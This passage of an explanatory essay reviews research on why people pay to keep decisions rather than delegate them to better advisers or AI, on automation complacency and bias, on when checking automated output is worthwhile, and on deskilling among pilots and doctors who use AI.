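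At that level, keeping the project and handing it over are two gambles that she regards as equally good. In the second part, the researchers show her both gambles again, mixed in with others and without any mention of projects or delegation. For each, she names the smallest certain sum she would accept in its place. If she cares only about the payoffs, the two sums should match. If she also values deciding, they should differ:

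value of the gamble she controls + value of deciding = value of the gamble the agent controls

In one of the games, success pays the principal 220 points if she runs her preferred version and 190 if the agent runs his, and failure pays her 100. Her best plan is an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points:

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

An agent who puts in an effort of 40 would earn her the same, since he pays for the effort:

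0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

If she cares only about expected money, she should therefore hand over the project to any agent who puts in 40 or more. Suppose she demands 60 instead. An agent who puts in 60 would earn her 154 points on average, so she is refusing agents who would earn her up to 18 points more than she can earn herself. Her control premium is 18 points, worth 1.08 Swiss francs at the experiment's exchange rate.

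Comparing expected payoffs alone would be misleading if a principal dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns. The second part accounts for this, because these preferences also affect the sums she names there. On average, the 69 principals valued the agent's gamble 16.7% more highly than their own, and 83% of them put a positive value on deciding for themselves. Measured by expected payoffs alone, the gap was 7.1%.

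When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the value people placed on deciding for themselves roughly doubled too. If it had been a small fixed sum, people could be expected to ignore it in important decisions. The stakes were still modest, with average total earnings of 75 francs, and nobody knows whether the proportion holds for a pension or an operation. The researchers also cite an anecdote from business. The planned merger of Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham in 1998, which would have been the largest ever, collapsed because the top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what. It went ahead two years later, after one chief executive had retired. Executives also have salaries and careers to protect, so we can't tell from this case how much they valued deciding for its own sake.

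Principals also valued making the decision themselves more when their interests were closely or perfectly aligned with the agent's than when the two conflicted. In two of the ten games, the principal and agent gained equally from either version of the project, so they had nothing to disagree about when choosing one. Alignment removes a practical reason for keeping control, because an aligned agent will choose what the principal would have chosen, but principals still wanted to make the choice themselves.

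Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a decision more when it also benefits someone else. If that explains their result, the result may not carry over to an AI with no interests of its own, because a person's decision would then benefit nobody else. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that people would lose interest in deciding once they knew an AI shared their aims.

### Paying to refuse an adviser who is always right

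*The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016) came closest to offering people perfect accuracy. In its first experiment, 26 people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes, one of which won £10. The results were random, though the researchers told participants that hidden rules made some shapes better than others. Everyone was right half the time, so a choice was worth £5 on average.

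After 120 rounds, participants could delegate each new choice to an adviser. They saw the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 3% to 100%, and fee, which they owed only if the adviser chose correctly. The researchers described the advisers as earlier participants, but a computer program had generated them.

Consider an adviser who is always right and charges £2. Hiring her brings in a certain £8, while choosing alone brings in £5 on average and nothing at all half the time. Someone who wanted the most money should hire her at any fee below £5. On average, however, participants became as likely to delegate as not only when an adviser was worth £7.53:

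control premium = £7.53 − £5.00 = £2.53

A person at that average would pay an infallible adviser at most £2.47. She would usually turn down an adviser who charged £3, giving up a certain £7 for a gamble worth £5.

Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because participants estimated their own accuracy at 49.9% on average, which was almost exactly right. They also erred mostly towards keeping control. They kept the choice 42% of the time when delegating would have earned more, but delegated only 3% of the time when keeping it would have earned more. The premium was similar, at £2.85, when a wrong choice lost £10 and a right one only avoided the loss, so participants wanted to keep even choices that could not earn them anything.

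In a second experiment, 25 people saw the two shapes before deciding whether to delegate. The premium was £4.00, or £3.22 after allowing for some overconfidence, though it varied widely between people. Participants estimated accurately how well they had been delegating, so they may have known that they were losing money by keeping control.

However, the typical participant in the first experiment gave up less than 60 pence, because each person's final payment included the average of ten randomly drawn rounds. Delegating also meant watching a screen with a message that the adviser was choosing. Some people may have picked the shapes themselves because it was slightly less boring. That is a real reason to keep a decision, but it would matter little in choosing a cancer treatment.

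It is also unclear whether participants believed the adviser was infallible. They had just spent 120 rounds looking for rules and done no better than chance, then read that somebody like them had been right every time. They had no way to check this, so in the terms used for a perfect AI, the adviser was accurate but not verified.

The £2.53 is also an average from a curve fitted to choices about advisers of every accuracy. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues do not report separately how people treated the infallible ones. If Dietvorst and Bharti are right, people should have hired infallible advisers more readily than slightly fallible ones who were worth the same after fees, and the premium would shrink as accuracy approached 100%. Researchers could test this by varying an adviser's accuracy and fee while holding its expected value constant, preferably with a machine as the adviser.

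### What people want from control

Whether people would also pay to keep a decision from a machine depends on why they want to make it themselves. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to separate three motives: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control significantly, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country.

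This makes it more likely that the control premium applies to AI. People who wanted only to escape the will of others might not mind delegating to a machine if they thought it had no will. People who wanted power over others would lose little by delegating a private decision. But people who want to rely on themselves give that up whether they delegate to a person or a program.

People don't seem to want every kind of involvement, though. Bartling and colleagues also let their participants pay to roll the dice that determined their earnings, instead of having the experimenter do it, but 91% of the principals would pay nothing. Picking between random shapes gave the London participants no more real influence than rolling dice would have, but they thought there were rules to discover. Plausibly, people pay to use their judgement, or to feel that they are using it, and have little interest in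 merely causing the result.

If everyone knew that a perfect AI's choice was best, a person who chose for herself could only match it or do worse, and she would find it harder to feel that her judgement mattered. She might then care as little about choosing as most people did about rolling the dice. But she might still want to choose for herself, just as people still do crosswords when the answers are printed on the back page.

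In experiments where people could adjust a model's forecasts, they were almost as satisfied when allowed only small adjustments as when allowed large ones. This suggests a compromise in which people keep some control but can change the forecasts only slightly. Any change to a perfectly accurate forecast would make it worse, and the lost accuracy would be a control premium, but a tight limit on adjustments would keep that premium small.

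### An AI that people could advise with or delegate to

In the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, participants could choose on every turn whether to use a real AI. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' valuations. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would privately accept or decline. Each person played three games, with access to the Advisor in one, the Coach in another and the Delegate in the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three. A player who used the Delegate could read its reasons but could not veto or change its move.

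The table shows what people said they would prefer in future games, how often they used each arrangement when making offers, and how much access to it changed the group's gains. The changes are relative to groups that had played without AI in an earlier experiment, and gains are given as a fraction of the most the group could have earned together.

| Arrangement | Preferred for future games | Offers made with its help | Change in group gains |
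|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +0.084 |
| No AI | 21% | – | – |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people prefer an arrangement that leaves them in control, even when another serves the group best. One participant who chose the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

The evidence that the Delegate served groups best is weak. Its effect was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three arrangements at once (p = 0.10). The estimate is also suspiciously large, because it implies that using the AI for about half of all offers helped more than using the same AI for everything. In simulations, groups made up entirely of AI agents earned 0.595 of the maximum, only 0.058 more than groups of people (0.537).

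The researchers attribute the difference to people spoiling good advice. When players asked the Advisor for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. But AI-assisted offers that other players accepted created almost as much value in the Advisor games as in the Delegate games. Most of the difference came from offers that people made without help, which were better in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers raised the standard of everyone's trades, but they acknowledge that able bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers in those games.

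Preferring the Advisor was also reasonable given what the players knew. They were deliberately not told that the AI bargained better than people, and it was far from perfect. Players also didn't clearly lose by keeping control. In the Delegate games, those who made all their own offers earned slightly more on average than those who used the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the Advisor as a control premium, but strictly speaking, that would require people to give up some payoff to keep control, and it's hard to find evidence here that they did.

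People's behavior also differed from their stated preferences. More than twice as many chose the Advisor as chose the Delegate in the survey, but they used the two at fairly similar rates when each was available. These results don't contradict each other, because the survey made people choose between the arrangements, while the games offered only one at a time. Someone who prefers an adviser may still accept a delegate if the alternative is doing all the work herself. Companies that sell only fully autonomous products could therefore attract many users who would have preferred something else.

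Before playing, the people who wanted no AI at all were the least confident in their own ability. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refuse help because they think they are better than the machine. One of them did claim to make better decisions alone, but first said they did not trust "AI bots".

### Moral decisions and opinions about AI

All these experiments concerned people's own earnings. When a decision could harm someone else, people may object to a machine making it for reasons that have little to do with performance. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People showed this aversion in all four areas, partly because they thought that machines could neither fully think nor feel, and it remained even when the decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to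 advice, or making it seem more expert or more able to feel, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but it was difficult to eliminate.

An AI could be accurate, aligned and verified but still unable to feel anything, so perfection in those three senses would not resolve this objection. However, the participants were judging whether a machine ought to make such decisions, rather than paying to keep the decisions for themselves. A good outcome in one case is also much weaker evidence about a machine than proof that it always decides well.

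People sometimes want to avoid making an unpleasant moral decision. Bartling and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher in which some people let someone with the same financial interests choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, even when they had no punishment to avoid. In such cases the value of deciding may be negative. A person could, without contradiction, think that no machine should decide who gets a scarce transplant and be relieved that she doesn't have to decide herself.

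If an AI replaces a government official who allocates school places, parents give up no decision of their own, because the official was already making it. A wish for self-reliance therefore gives them little reason to prefer the official. They may still want a human in the post because they can vote out the government that appointed the official, or because they want a person to listen to an appeal. A control premium measured with quiz bets can't show how much those reasons matter to them.

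Opinion surveys cover such decisions, but respondents give up nothing by their answers. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Many survey answers could reflect this softer aversion. For example, Dietvorst and Bharti, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, observed in 2020 that most Americans said they would not be comfortable riding in a self-driving car, although research suggested that early adoption could save hundreds of thousands of lives. The respondents were thinking of the cars of that time, which were far from perfect and unfamiliar to most of them, and they could say no without accepting a more dangerous or more expensive journey.

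## Why do people stop checking a system that is nearly always right?

Many people who hand a task to a machine are still responsible for watching it. A pilot monitors the autopilot, and a programmer reads the code an agent has written. People often do this badly, and aviation investigators have long called the problem complacency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance because of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of the research (Gawron, 2019), starts from this definition, which combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a behaviour (not watching) and a judgement (that the person should have watched). Experiments have shown the behaviour many times, but researchers still dispute the feeling and the judgement.

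### Watching four gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In a simple flight simulation on a computer, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. An automated routine monitored four gauges.

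Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the method used with a group of 24 people. When a gauge's pointer drifted from the middle, the routine normally lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

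Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some people the routine always caught 14 of them (87.5%), and for others always nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers warned everyone that the routine was not completely reliable, and told them to catch whatever it missed and to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people whose automated routine alternated were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose routine stayed the same caught only about a third on average. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to a constant routine improved but never caught up with the others.

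Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, which hardens each time the device behaves the same way. They had not expected that people using a routine of constant reliability would do about equally badly whether it missed two faults every ten minutes or seven. So people will stop checking even a system that is wrong nearly half the time, if its error rate is steady. The researchers suspected that complacency would also be a problem with systems more than 99% reliable, but they did not test any.

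### Missing advice and wrong advice

The routine in that experiment acted by itself, but many automated aids only tell a person what to do. These aids can fail by giving no advice when it is needed or by giving wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both failures in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what 80 students did in another flight simulation.

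The students followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make both mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

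On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of these instructions, and 23% followed all six, although a look at the gauge or map would have shown the mistake. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not overrate it.

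Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. They would have done better still if they had also looked at their gauges. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would no longer improve their overall results once it failed on about a fifth of events.

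After the first failure, people may expect more failures and become more careful. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) therefore studied only the first failure. Participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly over several trials, then failed without warning. For one group the aid disappeared, and for another it gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did, though people whose aid had disappeared took longer to make a diagnosis.

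Silence is not always the safer failure, however. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, people could tell that the aid was gone and that they had to make the diagnosis themselves. In Skitka's experiment, an aid that had missed an event looked the same as one with nothing to announce, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery can look the same as one that has detected no smoke.

### Competing demands on attention

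Another experiment in the 1993 paper helps to explain these results. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. They could spot the faults and were willing to look for them, and they stopped looking only when they also had a joystick and fuel tanks to manage.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) builds a general account on this finding. A person with several tasks can't attend to all of them. The target drifts off within seconds if she ignores the joystick, but usually nothing happens if she ignores the automated gauges, so she shifts her attention to the manual tasks. Because she checks the gauges less, she misses some of the system's failures. The system then seems more reliable than it is, and she checks it even less.

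Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the same process contributes to automation bias. Someone who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without taking in what it showed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found signs of the second problem in airline pilots who flew simulated flights in cockpits with electronic displays. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember seeing indications they would have expected, even though those indications had not been there.

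According to the 2010 review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if the cause is attention. A pilot's skill can't help her deal with a fault she is not looking at, and because the automation works during most of her practice, she learns to stop watching it. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which people could let an automated system classify characters as letters or numbers while they did another task by hand. A third of the pilots who took part kept using the system throughout a period when it was failing.

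Incident reports also suggest that attention is part of the explanation. Gawron cites Jones and Endsley, who analysed 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which somebody had lost track of the situation. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the person. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. In Gawron's example of distraction, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft losing height before it crashed near Miami in 1972.

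Attempts to make people check more seem to help only a little. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulation alone or in pairs, and pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed. Plausibly, this is because an instruction on the screen reminds people of the lesson, and nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event.

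Motivation may still matter. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link in a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

### What a check is worth

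So far, every missed fault has counted as the person's failure. But checking has a cost, and a simple rule shows when that cost is worth paying. A check pays if:

fault rate × chance of catching the fault × loss from a missed fault > cost of the check

Suppose a clerk approves payments that a program has prepared. A wrong payment costs $1,000, each check costs $1 of her time, and checking catches 80% of wrong payments. The total cost in the table is the cost of checking plus the average loss from wrong payments that get through.

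| Program's fault rate | Does she check? | Wrong payments per 10,000 | Total cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Yes | 4 | $1.40 |
| 0.2% | No | 20 | $2.00 |
| 0.1% | Yes | 2 | $1.20 |
| 0.1% | No | 10 | $1.00 |

At a fault rate of 0.2%, a check saves $1.60 on average and costs $1, so the clerk should check. At 0.1% it saves only 80 cents, so she should stop. The break-even rate is 0.125%. If the program improves from 0.2% to 0.1% and she stops checking, wrong payments rise from four to ten per 10,000, but the average total cost per payment falls from $1.40 to $1.00. An auditor who saw only the wrong payments would conclude that she had become complacent. Without checks, the fault rate would have to fall to 0.04%, a fifth of its original level, to let through as few wrong payments as when she was checking.

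The rule also shows which cases deserve a check. When a programmer approves an agent's commands, reading one that lists files takes about as long as reading one that deletes a database, but the possible loss from the second is much greater. If she gives both the same quick glance, she is probably checking the first too much and the second too little.

However, the clerk has to know the fault rate, and she learns it partly by checking. If an update raises the rate from 0.1% to 1%, unchecked payments will cost $10 each on average, compared with $3 if she checks them, and she may not find out for months. Some checks are therefore worth making even when they don't pay for themselves, because they reveal whether the program has changed.

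The example also assumes that the clerk catches 80% of faults however rare they are. If she grows bored and catches only 40%, the break-even rate doubles to 0.25%, and checking is no longer worthwhile even with the original program. A clerk who knows how little she notices could reasonably stop checking altogether. Someone who saw only the unchecked payments could not tell whether she had stopped through inattention or by sensible choice.

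If people knew that an AI was perfectly accurate, checking it for errors would never be worthwhile, however large the possible loss. Without that knowledge, they have to estimate how often it fails, and when the stakes are high, skipping checks is justified only if faults are extremely rare. If a single error by the clerk's program could lose $1 million, a $1 check would be worthwhile unless faults were rarer than one in 800,000. Establishing that from the program's record alone would take an enormous number of error-free cases.

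### When someone else bears the loss

The clerk's decision changes if most of the loss falls on other people. Suppose a wrong payment still costs $1,000 in total, but only $100 of that falls on her, perhaps through a smaller bonus. She still does all the checking, so her own break-even rate rises to 1.25%, ten times what it was.

If the program's fault rate is 1%, a check saves her 80 cents and costs her $1, so she doesn't make it. Each payment then costs $10 on average in total, compared with $3 if she had checked. She may be fully attentive and judge the program accurately, yet check far less than everyone else would want. Better training would not change her decision, but bearing a larger share of the loss or having an easier way to check might.

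People can also check too much. A manager who gets blamed for every wrong payment but doesn't pay for the clerk's time will want her to check everything. At a fault rate of 0.1%, this wastes 20 cents per payment. If she skips some checks, the manager may call her complacent even though she is closer to the best policy than he is.

Skitka's participants were students who received course credit and lost almost nothing if they missed a simulated fault, so some may have thought that a wrong button press didn't matter enough to justify checking the gauges. Pilots have much stronger reasons to check because they are on board the aircraft. They make the same errors in simulators, which suggests that low stakes don't explain everything, although a simulated crash doesn't hurt them either.

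### Is complacency a real cause?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers had diagnosed complacency without working out how often people should have checked. Someone watching several gauges will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a fault appears, even if she divides her attention perfectly. A missed fault is therefore not evidence of complacency. Researchers would have to calculate how often she should have looked at the gauge and show that she looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's remark from 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

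This is a serious problem for the 1993 experiment, which measured how many faults people caught but not how often they looked. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the other tasks, so someone who concentrated on the joystick and missed a gauge might have been following instructions.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes the kind of standard that Moray asked for. It assigns penalties to the different ways people could divide their attention in a flight simulation of this type, then calculates which way has the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary, by the model's measure.

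The clerk should check less as her program improves, but reliability made no difference to the best strategy in these simulations, probably because even the better routine was poor. It missed one fault in eight, a rate so far above any plausible break-even point that checking was worthwhile with either version.

The original results also contain some evidence that people were checking too little. The group whose routine alternated caught far more faults, yet did just as well with the joystick and the fuel. Watching the gauges more closely apparently did little harm to their other tasks, so the other groups could have done it too. Someone weighing the effort of checking against its benefits should also have looked more often when the routine missed seven faults every ten minutes than when it missed two. But people with a constant routine did not catch a significantly larger share of faults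 when it failed more often. This falls short of the proof Moray wanted, but it is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader complaint in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that complacency is a folk label, a familiar word that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. An investigator finds that a crew missed a fault and concludes that they were complacent, but his only evidence is that they missed it. Writers also define complacency with equally vague terms, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking it down into measurable parts. As a result, no accident could show that the explanation was wrong.

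In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended several concepts that critics had attacked, including situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, that researchers can measure them separately from performance, and that they lead to testable predictions. The concepts also help diagnose why an operator missed a fault. An operator who had too much to do needs less work, while one who trusted the system too much needs better information about its faults.

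Dekker and Hollnagel are right about many accident reports, since a missed fault can't be the only evidence for why someone missed it. They are less convincing about the experiments, because Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that people would catch fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and the results could have proved the prediction wrong.

But these results support an explanation based on attention and habit better than one based on self-satisfaction. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the main findings, including the effects of varying the automation's reliability and of occasionally handing control back to the operator. If a simulation this simple can behave like a complacent operator, the behaviour doesn't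 require a complacent attitude.

Direct measures of the attitude are also open to doubt. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency. One item, which Gawron reproduces, says that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers, and a person could agree with that simply because it is true. Gawron also reports a 2001 experiment in which 40 students with high or low scores used the flight simulation. The high scorers were worse at spotting the automation's failures, but they were also worse at the task they did by hand with a joystick. Scores on the questionnaire were strongly correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday lapses of attention (0.71). The questionnaire may therefore identify people who find it hard to concentrate on anything, whether or not they trust the machine.

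### Accepting a language model's answer

A pilot who doubts an automated warning can look at a gauge, but someone who asks a language model a question often has nothing to check the answer against. The model may also write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people were given puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

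In the first experiment, people with the assistant did about 25 percentage points better than people without it when the assistant was right, and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the effect.

The effort of checking can't easily explain this. It takes a few seconds to work out that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Most of the flight simulations also gave people another task, but these participants had only the puzzle, so competition for attention is a less plausible explanation here. People may have treated the assistant's answer as a reason to stop thinking about the puzzle, which would be automation bias without a competing task.

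Still, relying on an assistant like this could improve people's results overall. Their results rise by 25 points when it is right and fall by 15 when it is wrong, so they would break even if it answered three in eight puzzles correctly. Real assistants do much better than that on puzzles of this kind. As with Skitka's automated aid, people could follow wrong answers that they should have caught and still do better than they would have alone. The calculation assumes that people would rely on the assistant to the same extent however accurate it was.

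Unlike the red warning light in the 1993 simulation, language models explain their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of 308 people that an explanation made participants more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

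People seem to have treated the explanation as evidence for the answer, but both came from the same model, so a mistake in one could easily carry over into the other. A source is more like the pilot's gauge, because a reader can open it and see whether it supports the answer. Checking takes time, though, and a reader who has found the last 20 sources accurate has less reason to open the next one.

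## What happens to human skill when a machine does the work?

A clerk who has stopped checking a program's payments can start again tomorrow if she still knows what a wrong payment looks like. After ten years of leaving the checks to the program, she may have forgotten, and a colleague who joined after the program arrived may never have learned.

The clerk has lost an ability because a system now does the work, which is called deskilling. Medical educators call her colleague's problem never-skilling. OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* credits both terms to a 2025 framework in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with mis-skilling, in which a trainee adopts a tool's errors as her own reasoning. One common explanation, which *Ontological deskilling* sets out for medicine, is that people who delegate a task lose the chance to repeat it, get corrected and consolidate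 what they know. People can also lose only part of a skill, keeping the movements but losing the judgement that guided them.

### Flying by hand and keeping track of the flight

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. In a NASA flight simulator, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoning a landing and climbing away). A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

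The researchers tested the pilots' hand-flying skills by varying the level of automation. Pilots flew on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows how to steer), or by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or well off course.

All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly on the basic instruments, but only two still practised flying with them even occasionally. Most flew well anyway. During arrivals on basic instruments, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes, compared with 4 speeds and 1 altitude on autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the hectic missed approach, where they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.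 Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand skills as a little rusty.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it from point to point. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, keeping track of their own position and resetting the equipment at each stage. None of them still practised this. The table shows how many made an operationally significant error in each task.

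| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a navigation error. The others still knew how to work the radios, but they made errors when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud and then failed to begin the descent to it. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

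The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

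Casner and colleagues tested these pilots only once and had no comparison group, so some of them may never have been good at navigating by beacon. Better evidence that pilots lose this ability comes from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. The pilots in that study trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. Their hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures, sense of position and mental arithmetic deteriorated significantly.

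The 747 pilots hadn't stopped flying, though, and airlines expect crews to check the computer's work, which should keep them in practice. To find out whether the pilots were following along, the researchers asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

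Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they program it and stop paying attention. If so, a person who stops checking a reliable system misses its faults and also loses practice. But a correlation across 16 people is weak evidence, and pilots whose minds wander may navigate worse in any aircraft.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

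In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). There is much less evidence that any doctor has lost skills. Most discussion relies on a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

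In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

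| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, the doctors also found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it arrived, though that difference was not statistically significant. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had become worse only at working alone, their rate with AI should therefore have been above the earlier 28.4%. Something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

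Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests that busier doctors may have paid less attention to each examination. That is possible, but the extra patients partly replaced people who would have come for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations. The change in the mix of patients seems a bigger problem. The researchers could adjust for the later patients being slightly younger and more often male, but they did not know why more than a third of all the patients had been referred.

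Chance may also explain part of the drop. Centres or doctors with unusually good results in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the two with the lowest rates fell less. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean might explain the large falls at the better centres, though they also suggest that doctors who detect fewer adenomas have less room to get worse. However, most doctors' rates fell and only four rose, which is evidence against chance as the explanation.

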